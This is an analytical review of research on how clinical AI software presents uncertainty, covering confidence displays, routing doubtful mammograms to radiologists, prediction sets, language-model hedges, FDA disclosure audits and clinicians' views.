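Uncertainty displays can speed up clinicians or slow them down. The physicians who reviewed spinal scans took an average of 38.6 seconds with the uncertainty information and 45.2 seconds without it. In the breast cancer experiment, low confidence scores lengthened the time to a diagnosis, and some of the explanatory features increased participants' stress.

These results do not necessarily conflict. A good display should speed up the reliable cases and slow down the doubtful ones. If it saved 5 seconds on each of 90 reliable scans and added 45 seconds to each of 10 doubtful ones, the total time would not change, but the clinician would spend more of it where it was most useful. The average time per case would not show this shift. Researchers would need to report times separately for cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong, because extra time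 might prevent an error when the recommendation is wrong but is wasted when it is right.

Showing uncertainty can also affect clinicians' confidence in their own decisions. In the staffing study, participants' confidence was 5.00 out of 7 without the shaded band, 3.94 with it, and 4.44 when they could also see how earlier forecasts had turned out. A drop in confidence is appropriate if the forecast is doubtful, but many of these participants misread the band, so some of the drop may have come from confusion.

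### Why the effects may be small

Like abstention, a low-confidence warning is useful only if the clinician can do better than the software on that case. According to Poelitz and colleagues, the scores did not help participants in the 2020 experiment because the participants also struggled with the cases where the software had low confidence.

Blurred images and unusual lesions are often difficult for clinicians as well as for software. This should matter less when the clinician has information that the software lacks. A nurse may know that a patient with an uncertain sepsis score has looked increasingly unwell over the past hour, whereas a dermatologist in an online experiment sees only the image the software was given. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much displaying the software's confidence could help at the bedside.

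Showing people why software is uncertain can even reassure them wrongly, if its reasons match their own doubts. Wang and colleagues asked the blood-cell experts whether they agreed with a classification, then showed them which parts of the image had made the software uncertain. In four responses to wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, the experts became more confident, explaining that the software's sources of uncertainty matched their own.

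Even a clinician with useful extra information has to combine it with the software's probability, and this is harder than it looks. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds after both opinions = odds before × factor from the clinician's reading × factor from the software

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist's finding on an X-ray multiplies the odds by 4, and so does the software's result. Together they raise the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But this is correct only if the two readings are unrelated among patients with the same true diagnosis. If the software's result is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw and adds no new information, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

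Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treat their own information and the AI's prediction as independent, and give the prediction too little weight. In the example, a radiologist who made both mistakes might multiply by 2 instead of 4 for the software and arrive at 47%. That estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how much the two readings overlap. A more precise probability on the screen would not fix either mistake, because the radiologist would still not know how much of it was new information. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a human than to both.

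The lay experiment suggests that people don't use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the visual puzzles after the fact, accepting the software's answer if its top probability was much higher than its second and otherwise keeping the participant's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants, who saw the same probabilities. It might do less well on new puzzles because the researchers applied it retrospectively.

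Some people also misread the display. Rollwagen and colleagues asked participants to pick out the days when the forecast was most or least uncertain, which are the days when the shaded band is widest or narrowest. Average scores were between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. The same people scored at least 0.94 at finding days that needed a staffing change. An information button beside the chart explained that a wider band means a more uncertain forecast, so a short explanation is evidently not enough.

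The format in which software shows its uncertainty may matter. Rollwagen and her co-authors cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance on the software more appropriately when it showed uncertainty as a frequency, such as "30 out of 100". They also cite interviews by Prabhudesai and colleagues with 17 lay people who used software to estimate house prices. Information about uncertainty made them think more analytically and rely on the software less. The results of both studies are more encouraging than those of the clinical experiments.

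The confidence figure may also be wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this is why clinicians' confidence did not rise in an earlier study of AI support for skin diagnosis, which displayed uncalibrated scores. Clinicians who see a mistaken diagnosis marked as 98% certain have good reason to disregard similar scores later. Even a calibrated figure is little help if it does not show clinicians which cases to check. Warnings in words have the same weakness. In a puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that warnings based on a model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good because they were often misplaced.

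Clinicians might learn from experience which figures to believe. Rechkemmer and Yin, as summarised by Poelitz and her co-authors, found that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of advice more than the confidence the software states. But the physicians who treated fictitious patients learned little, even though they found out immediately whether each patient recovered. After 60 patients, they still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the group the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" and 51 for the other group, when the correct answer was 50 for both. On a real ward, clinicians often get feedback days later or not at all.

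Finally, many displays guard against clinicians accepting bad advice, which is less common than ignoring good advice. A perfect warning that stopped the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study from ever switching to a wrong answer would have prevented 82 errors in 5,352 answers, raising accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Adopting all the correct advice they ignored would have raised it by 23 points. In the melanoma study, too, clinicians using the software scored 73%, while the software alone scored 81%. In such settings, high confidence figures that persuade clinicians to accept good advice could help more than low ones that put them off bad advice. But high figures can also lead people to accept bad advice, as they did in the breast cancer experiment.

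### What the experiments cannot settle

None of these clinicians were treating a real patient. Dermatologists may pay less attention to a warning in an online survey than in a clinic, because missing a melanoma in the survey harms no one and can't lead to a lawsuit. They may also pay more attention, because they know researchers are studying their answers and they have no patients waiting. The mix of cases was also artificial. Half the distinct lesions in the melanoma study were melanomas, whereas most suspicious moles in ordinary practice are harmless, so a clinic would see far more false alarms for each cancer found.

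The lack of improvement is hard to interpret because the samples were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 75%, a trial would need about 7,500 independent readings in each group. The melanoma study had 1,714 readings in each of the rounds with software. Comparing the same clinicians on the same images reduces the number of readings needed, but the study could still have missed a benefit of two percentage points. Many hospitals would consider 20 more correct diagnoses in every 1,000 worth adding a line of text.

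Small samples can also exaggerate harm. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainees who used software to assess children for autism were right 0% of the time when the software was wrong. But the study included only 42 decisions made with the software, and its percentages imply that the 0% is based on four of them. The study is still somewhat relevant here, because the screen showed no probabilities and the clinicians' confidence was high whether or not the software was right.

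A better experiment would show one group of clinicians the advice alone, a second group the advice with the software's real confidence figures, and a third group the advice with the same figures shuffled among the cases. If the second and third groups behaved alike, clinicians would be reacting to the presence of a number and not to its value. The FDA already expects many makers of image-reading software to run reader studies, so these makers could add the groups without designing a new kind of trial, though they would need to recruit more readers.

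A legal requirement is harder to test. In these experiments, the researchers chose the software and designed the display, and in the melanoma and staffing studies they also made tutorial videos for participants. Under a mandate, makers with poorly calibrated models would have to show a figure too, and a maker who objected to the rule could put the figure in small grey type. Participants also saw at most a few dozen cases, while a nurse might see a sepsis score hundreds of times a month and stop noticing the range beside it. A mandated display could therefore help less than an experimental one. But a mandate could also require every product to use the same format, so clinicians would only have to learn to read it once. An experiment with a single product can't measure that benefit.

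## Experiments that withhold, defer or reword uncertain advice

When software shows a confidence figure, clinicians have to decide how to respond to it, and in most experiments the figure has not made them more accurate. Makers can instead design the software to pass doubtful cases to a person, list several possible answers, or word its answer more tentatively. The evidence is strongest for passing cases on and includes a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, but nearly all of it comes from breast screening. The main experiments on lists and wording recruited members of the public.

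### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software that handles the clear cases could save a great deal of work. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated an arrangement they call decision referral. The software scores each scan from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and the maker sets two thresholds. Scans below the lower threshold are classed as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious. The rest go to a radiologist, who isn't shown the software's assessment.

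The researchers tested this on 82,851 scans from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

On its own, the software was less accurate than the average radiologist, but combining the two worked better than either alone. The software classified only the cases with extreme scores, on which it outperformed the radiologists. It correctly cleared 63% of all scans.

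Other thresholds gave quite different results. One cleared 74% of scans but found no more cancers than a radiologist did. A more cautious one cleared 45% and raised sensitivity to 93.3%, but it would have wrongly flagged 90 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 66 for a radiologist. A hospital that knew only that the software "refers uncertain cases" could not tell which of these results to expect.

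The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, right or wrong. It also left out cancers that screening had missed, so a sensitivity of 89.8% means detecting 89.8% of the cancers that two radiologists had found between them. Vara, the software's developer, funded the study.

Fixed thresholds don't account for how good the clinicians are. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to estimate whether the software or the clinician does better at each possible software score. Each case must include the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

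Suppose the software gave 100 past scans the same score, one at which it reports cancer, and 10 of the women had cancer. The software was right about those 10 and wrong about the other 90. Clinicians found 8 of the 10 cancers and correctly cleared 80 of the 90 healthy women. Deferring to clinicians at this score would avoid 80 false alarms but miss two cancers. Whoever configures CoDoC has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, which determines whether deferring is worthwhile.

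CoDoC with deferral to the usual double reading would have cut recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 on past scans from 25,856 women in the United Kingdom, while finding about as many cancers. Readings per scan would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7. These figures are based on opinions that radiologists gave while reading an ordinary mix of scans. Radiologists who saw only the difficult third of scans deferred to them might perform better or worse.

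Dvijotham and his co-authors also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of them but did not help the two most accurate. The researchers then trained CoDoC on the same cases they used to test it, which should have inflated its results, and still found almost no room for improvement, because radiologists were no better than those two products on the cases where the products were unsure. A regulator that required software to defer uncertain cases to clinicians could ask makers to run the same check before deployment.

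### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested routing on women attending screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial product that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

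| Outcome | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Their rate is a good test of whether the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction.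 It did narrowly meet its target of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can use a score to decide how much human attention a scan gets. It found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. But the score measured the risk of cancer rather than the software's uncertainty. A radiologist read every scan, and a second radiologist read those most likely to show cancer. Scans with a middling score, where the software was arguably least sure, got only one reader. The scheme that Leibig and colleagues simulated would have sent such scans to a radiologist and let the software decide the rest.

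The trial also cannot show whether displaying the score helped. Radiologists saw it in their list of cases and beside the image, and Hernström and colleagues hoped it would lead them to look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. After a first look, radiologists could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. The software group had the routing, the visible score and the marks together, so any of the three could have produced the extra detections. A third group with the same routing but a hidden score would have separated them.

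Germany's PRAIM study is closer to decision referral, and used a later version of the software that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of scans "normal" and classed 1.5% as highly suspicious. It showed nothing at first for the suspicious scans, but if the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert called the "safety net" appeared and pointed to the area of concern. The remaining scans got no tag or alert.

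Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some used it mainly for scans already tagged "normal", so the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrects for this. Their result agrees with MASAI's but depends on that correction.

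### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers, which is larger when the software's uncertainty is higher. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested these sets with 450 paid participants on three tasks, which included recognising objects in photographs and identifying emotions in text. For each task, 50 people worked without a set, 50 saw a set of fixed size, and 50 saw a conformal set.

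People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 means that the average person with a conformal set would do better than about 69% of those with a fixed list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage must come from the conformal sets being shorter on average, from their length showing how unsure the software was, or from both, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. If the advantage came mostly from the shorter lists, it has little to do with disclosing uncertainty.

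Participants were also fastest with conformal sets on two of the tasks. On the emotion task, participants given no list were fastest, perhaps because reading the options took longer than thinking of an answer.

Unlike mistakes in diagnosis, mistakes in recognising household objects are all about equally bad. Suppose the software lists each diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 15%, and for a patient with a headache it lists migraine and tension headache. It would leave out a brain haemorrhage at 10%, although a doctor would order a scan at a much lower probability. The 90% guarantee would still hold across patients, but a doctor who treated the list as complete could miss the one diagnosis that needed urgent action.

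According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a related problem is that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. With a calibrated probability, a clinician can weigh the harm of each possible mistake by how likely it is. A set of three diagnoses does not show whether the first has a probability of 70% or 30%, so the clinician has to guess or rely on prior knowledge. Showing the probabilities beside the diagnoses would help, but it would put numbers back on the screen.

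### Saying it in words

A language-model assistant can put its doubt into the answer itself, and the wording seems to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A rule that only required makers to "express uncertainty" would allow either phrase.

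A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. The diagnosis of an infection might be right, for example, but the choice of drug uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more specific information about uncertainty helps. Their 192 participants were American adults with a university degree and no medical job. Each judged a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions, four of which the model had got wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the text with uncertain words shaded red.

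| Uncertainty shown for | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words made them agree with the model more, by about as much when it was wrong (52% to 57%) as when it was right (83% to 89%), possibly because most words in any answer are easy to predict, and an answer with only a few words shaded red can look reassuring. The shading also reflects the model's uncertainty about its next word, not about the medical claim.

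More worryingly, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps followed fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty information. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design, so the differences between groups may not come from the level of detail.

Hedges can work well if they appear on the advice that is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of a model placing puzzle pieces that the viewers could not see. With the model's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages described the piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong and placed the hedges themselves. The model's own uncertainty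 was a poor substitute. It was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

I think this is the most useful result on wording because it separates how people respond to warnings from how well a model places them, which a mandate could easily confuse. People respond sensibly to a well-placed warning. A rule can require makers to include warnings, but it cannot make a model better at identifying its own errors.

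### Errors, workload and the patients left over

The table compares the approaches. Only the first two rows come from real patients.

| Approach | Errors caught | Workload | What happens to uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More readers for high-risk scans (MASAI) | 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women | 44% fewer readings | One radiologist, or two if the risk is high |
| "Normal" tags and a safety net (PRAIM) | 1.0 more cancer found per 1,000 women | Less time on "normal" scans than on others | Ordinary reading, with no tag or alert |
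| Prediction sets | More right answers than with fixed lists | Faster on two of three tasks | A longer list to choose from |
| Hedges on known errors, with precise descriptions | Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78% to 36% | No figure for time | Up to the user |
| Uncertainty for the whole answer, steps or words | No significant change | No significant change in time, but fewer checks with the diagram | Up to the user |

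Routing is the only one of these approaches that guarantees some human attention for patients with uncertain results. It can do this because screening programmes already have radiologists waiting to read scans. In MASAI, the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse received standard double reading. Sepsis alarms have no equivalent group of clinicians waiting to review each case, so a hospital has to decide in advance who will examine a patient whose score is withheld at night, and how soon. Otherwise, that patient may get less attention than one with a low score.

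The saving also depends on starting with two readers per mammogram, and American hospitals generally use one. In a simulation with American scans, Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC could cut human readings by 53%, which would leave more than half of the scans with no human reader. The same method could therefore be a modest staffing change in Sweden but a much more radical step in the United States.

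Drift is also harder to notice with routing than with a displayed risk score. A clinician who sees the score may notice that something is odd, but a drifting threshold sends cases to the wrong place without any visible sign. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography software ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without affecting care, the data differed enough from earlier data that the thresholds needed resetting. Even in MASAI, the top score was meant to cover about 10% of scans but covered only 7.2%. A rule requiring routing would need to make someone responsible for checking the thresholds at each hospital.

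### Do clinicians relax when the software raises no doubt?

Marking some cases as doubtful implies that the rest are safe. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, with 60 of them among the 200 it flags as uncertain. Clinicians who check every case equally carefully might catch half the errors, or 50. If the flags lead them to catch 45 of the 60 flagged errors but only 4 of the other 40, the total is 49, so patients are no better off even though the flags directed attention to the cases where errors were more common.

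Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in the PRAIM study spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag. The tag may have led them to relax, but normal scans are also easier to read. The researchers did not time radiologists who worked without the software, so the data don't show how long the same scans would have taken without it.

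The cancer counts are more informative. The software also classified the scans of women in the comparison group, whose radiologists reported without it. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans the software classified as "normal", or 23 per 100,000. In the software group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. The lower rate is consistent with radiologists relaxing when the software calls a scan normal, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance and the two groups already differed before the software was used.

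Other figures from the same scans suggest that radiologists stayed alert. They sent about 5% of "normal" scans to a joint review in both groups, and recalled slightly more of these women in the software group (12 per 1,000, compared with 11). But for more than half the women in the software group, the second radiologist worked without the software, which would hide some of the effect if the first radiologist relaxed.

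Even on the worst reading, radiologists missed few extra cancers. They found 16 fewer among the software group's "normal" scans than the roughly 36 expected at the comparison group's rate. In the same group, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses from scans that radiologists had first judged unsuspicious. MASAI also suggests a small loss, since interval cancers would probably have risen if radiologists had missed many more cancers in low-scoring scans. However, better detection in high-scoring scans could have hidden a rise among the low-scoring ones.

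Breast screening is an easy test of this risk because cancer is rare among the scans the software clears. In an emergency department where one patient in ten has sepsis, the patients with low scores would include many more cases that clinicians could miss. Radiologists also often overruled the software. In MASAI they recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, and in PRAIM they rejected about half of the safety-net alerts.

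In both studies, radiologists had to look at the image before they saw the software's marks or alerts. Eisemann and colleagues think this order limits automation bias, but PRAIM did not apply it to the "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their list before they opened the scan.

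## What products on the market disclose and what clinicians say they want

Outside experiments, CDS software usually shows clinicians a probability or a risk label and nothing about how reliable it is. The public documents on regulated products often omit even basic accuracy figures. Clinicians who have used such software say they want accuracy figures, independent checks and a clear account of the software's limits. Hardly anyone has measured whether clinicians use this information once they have it.

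### What 130 deployed tools show

A scoping review examined how deployed tools present uncertainty. The reviewers searched three databases for papers in English published by the end of March 2024 and selected 130 tools from the 3,897 results and the references in the papers they read. They counted a tool as deployed if clinicians used it in practice, researchers had validated it through such use, or its developers had made it publicly accessible. The tool also had to have learned from data, which even a simple regression model does.

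Ninety of the 130 tools showed some uncertainty in their output, but 68 of those gave only a probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". Six put a confidence interval around a probability or score. Others gave the probability as a frequency, such as 10 out of 100 people, which may be easier to understand but adds no information about how far to trust it. The remaining 40 tools include some whose papers did not make clear what the user sees.

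The tools also used the same signals to mean different things. In one, green meant the patient's risk was low, while in another, a greener result meant the estimate had a smaller error. A clinician who used both could mistake a reliable estimate of high risk for a low-risk result. A mandate that required a confidence display but let each maker choose the colours would not prevent this confusion.

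Fifty-one tools sorted patients into risk levels such as "low" and "high". Among all the tools that classified patients, only 35 had papers that explained the rule for doing so, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One set the cut-off for low risk at 50%, so a patient with a 49% chance of the event would have been "low risk".

BASH-GN, a public calculator for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, shows how a bare probability can confuse people. The reviewers entered the details of a 54-year-old woman with high blood pressure and loud snoring, and got a result of 30.9%, labelled "low risk". The screen did not make clear what the figure referred to. It could mean any of the following:

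- Of 100 similar patients, 31 have sleep apnoea on at least some nights.
- This patient has sleep apnoea on 31% of nights.
- This patient has episodes during 31% of the time she is asleep.

On the first reading, she probably does not have the disorder, and a sleep study could settle the question. On the other two, she has it, and the figure describes its severity. Adding a range would not help, because "31% (29% to 33%)" is just as ambiguous. The reviewers suggest a full sentence like the first reading. This wording needs no new statistics, and a regulator could check it by looking at the screen.

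Developers mostly tested how well their tools separated patients with the condition from those without it. Of the 130 papers, 96 used the area under the curve or the curve itself, and 66 used measures such as sensitivity and specificity. None of these measures shows whether about 31% of patients given a 31% probability have the condition. Only one paper tested how an explicit "unsure" output affected decisions, by checking whether it reduced the number of missed cases. Answering "unsure" can reduce that number by itself, and the test would not show what clinicians then did for those patients.

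The PubMed search left out papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned images, so the review covers little software like the mammogram reader. It also depends on what developers published, and a commercial product may have changed by the time a hospital buys it.

### What FDA summaries leave out

For most AI devices, the FDA publishes an evidence summary, which the maker usually prepares. Several research teams have audited these summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined only the 168 devices authorised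 in 2024. The table gives the share of all devices in each audit for which the information was public.

| Audit | Devices authorised | Sensitivity | Specificity | Information about groups of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1995 to July 2023 | 24.0% | 22.0% | Performance in any subgroup: 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | Up to August 2024 | 20.3% | 19.5% | Data by sex: 16.1%; by age: 13.0% |
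| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 32.1% | 29.2% | Sex of test patients: 43.5%; race or ethnicity: 15.5% |

These percentages make disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. The FDA's list includes scanners and software that sharpens images, for which sensitivity to a disease may be meaningless. The summaries are also much shorter than the full submissions, which can run to hundreds of pages, and a maker may put figures in the manual that it leaves out of the summary. The audits still measure what an outsider can find out, which is what matters to a hospital choosing a product.

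It is unclear how many summaries include calibration or confidence intervals. Lin and colleagues looked for calibration, and Almarie and colleagues recorded confidence intervals where summaries gave them, but they mainly report results for measures such as sensitivity. A summary that omits sensitivity cannot give a confidence interval for it, so at most 24% of the devices in the first audit and 32% of those in the second could have had a confidence interval for sensitivity.

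The missing confidence intervals matter because many of the tests were small. In Lin and colleagues' audit, the median sample size was 300 among the 323 devices that stated one. If 30 of 300 patients had the disease and the software found 27 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%.

Lin and colleagues found that subgroup performance was reported for 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. The FDA's 2021 recommendations on transparency and bias may have contributed to this increase, but most makers still did not follow them. Reporting of safety assessments fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

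The 2026 audits also found large gaps. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) checked 519 summaries for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including fairness and robustness. About a quarter had no evidence on any of them, and none covered all six. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) read 1,227 summaries with a language model that was around 80% accurate on most items. The model found clinical testing in 54% of the summaries and tests of the clinician and software together in 27%.

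Even that 27% probably overstates how often makers tested whether software improves decisions. One of the researchers' examples is a study of how much measurements varied between operators, which would not show whether clinicians relied on the software appropriately.

Information about training data is also hard to find. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documents of 14 healthcare AI products. All 14 described the input and output, but only five disclosed where the training data came from, and only three disclosed when they were collected. Overall scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Vara, which developed the software used in Germany's PRAIM study, scored highest, and the products with no scientific publications scored lowest.

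Published studies fill only a few of the gaps in regulatory documents. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found 545 validation studies of radiology products, of which 83 reported results for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. The most studied product was Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, and 16 of its 34 studies reported such results.

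### The Epic sepsis model

A maker's figures can differ widely from a hospital's results, as they did for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic's documentation gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers who tested the model on their own hospital's patients reported 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) cite the model as a prominent failure because it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

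About 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would have caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and raised alerts for 180 patients, so roughly seven alerts in eight were false. Staff who get that many false alarms have good reason to ignore the alerts, which makes the true ones less useful.

Epic has since released the second version that Wong and colleagues tested. If the first-hour cases they excluded are counted as missed, that version caught about 42% of cases at Michigan, compared with 33% for the first version. But Wong and colleagues chose the alert threshold, and the two studies may not have counted cases in the same way, so this is only weak evidence that the second version is better.

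A disclosure rule that required a performance statement with a confidence interval probably would not have revealed the gap. Epic's figures could have been correct for the hospitals that supplied its test data, and a narrow interval would only have made them look more dependable. A range beside each patient's score would not have helped much either, since the usual methods of calculating it leave out differences between hospitals. The statement would have been more useful if it had explained how Epic defined sepsis and how early an alert had to come to count as a success. A hospital could then have seen whether the test resembled its own use of the score.

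The American source attributes, which came later, would have shown whether anyone had tested the model on outside data, but not how large the difference was at Michigan.

Harm reports submitted to the FDA would be unlikely to expose such a gap, even for a regulated device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the agency's adverse event database does not capture the most significant risks of AI devices, such as unrepresentative training data. A missed case of sepsis also doesn't look like a malfunction, because no alert appears and staff may have no reason to think the software should have raised one.

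The hospital found the problem by comparing the model's scores with what happened to its own patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy, and another in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI did. The surveys seem to have covered different groups of hospitals, but both suggest that many would not notice a gap like Michigan's. A disclosure duty that applied only to makers would not help those hospitals notice one.

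### What clinicians ask for

For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), Kuang, Fong and colleagues spoke to 20 doctors in ten individual interviews and two focus groups. The doctors worked at a public clinic in Singapore that had started using Lunit's chest X-ray software in January 2025. The software labeled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal" and marked suspicious areas on a heat map. Doctors could act on a "normal" result immediately, but a radiologist still read every X-ray by the next day.

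Several doctors wanted what regulators call a performance statement. One said the software should meet the same standard as any medical test: "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity, what's the gold standard we are comparing against?" Another wanted an independent body to test the system and keep auditing it. A third had been briefed on the software's high sensitivity and was reassured that a "normal" result was most likely correct.

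The clinic had lowered the software's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal X-rays. In local validation, this gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Doctors complained that the software "overcalled", and many preferred to wait for the radiologist when it reported an abnormality.

The validation figures may have understated the problem at the clinic. Between May and July 2025, the software labelled 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) abnormal. At the sensitivity and specificity measured in validation, it would have flagged about 48% if 30% of the X-rays were truly abnormal, and 61% if half were. The clinic may have had an unusually high share of abnormal X-rays, but Kuang and colleagues note that many in primary care show nothing important. The software may also have raised more false alarms in daily use than in the validation study. A running count of "abnormal" results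 is simple to produce, and would have shown doctors how often the software flagged X-rays, which the briefing did not.

Some requests concerned the individual patient. Doctors wanted the software to compare an X-ray with earlier ones, since it would mark a shrinking patch of pneumonia as abnormal without showing that the patient was improving. One doctor would have trusted the result more if they could discuss the case with the software, as with a radiologist. Another could not decide what to do when several areas of the heat map lit up at once. A percentage beside "abnormal" would not have met any of these needs, though a ranking of the marked areas might have helped with the last.

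The radiologist's role seems to have mattered most to the doctors, who accepted the software because a radiologist would still check every X-ray and share responsibility for mistakes. Doctors who felt less sure of their own reading tended to wait for the radiologist's report, so those with the most to gain from a reliable confidence display might also be the least willing to act on one.

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, studied 30 clinicians who look for melanoma: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Twenty-six were in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools in research or in the clinic.

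One dermatologist wanted to see the training and test data, the algorithm's design, how its developers had processed the images, all the performance metrics, validation on the dermatologist's own patients, and the limitations. This is far more than most FDA summaries contain. Nearly all of it describes the product, and a hospital could review it once before buying.

Yet many of the experienced clinicians looked at the AI's answer only after deciding for themselves. Some did this deliberately so that the software would not influence their first judgement. They used the answer to confirm their decision, and one melanographer said, "I quite like it when AI agrees with me." A dermatologist described switching off a tool that marks changes in moles because it circled so many of them.

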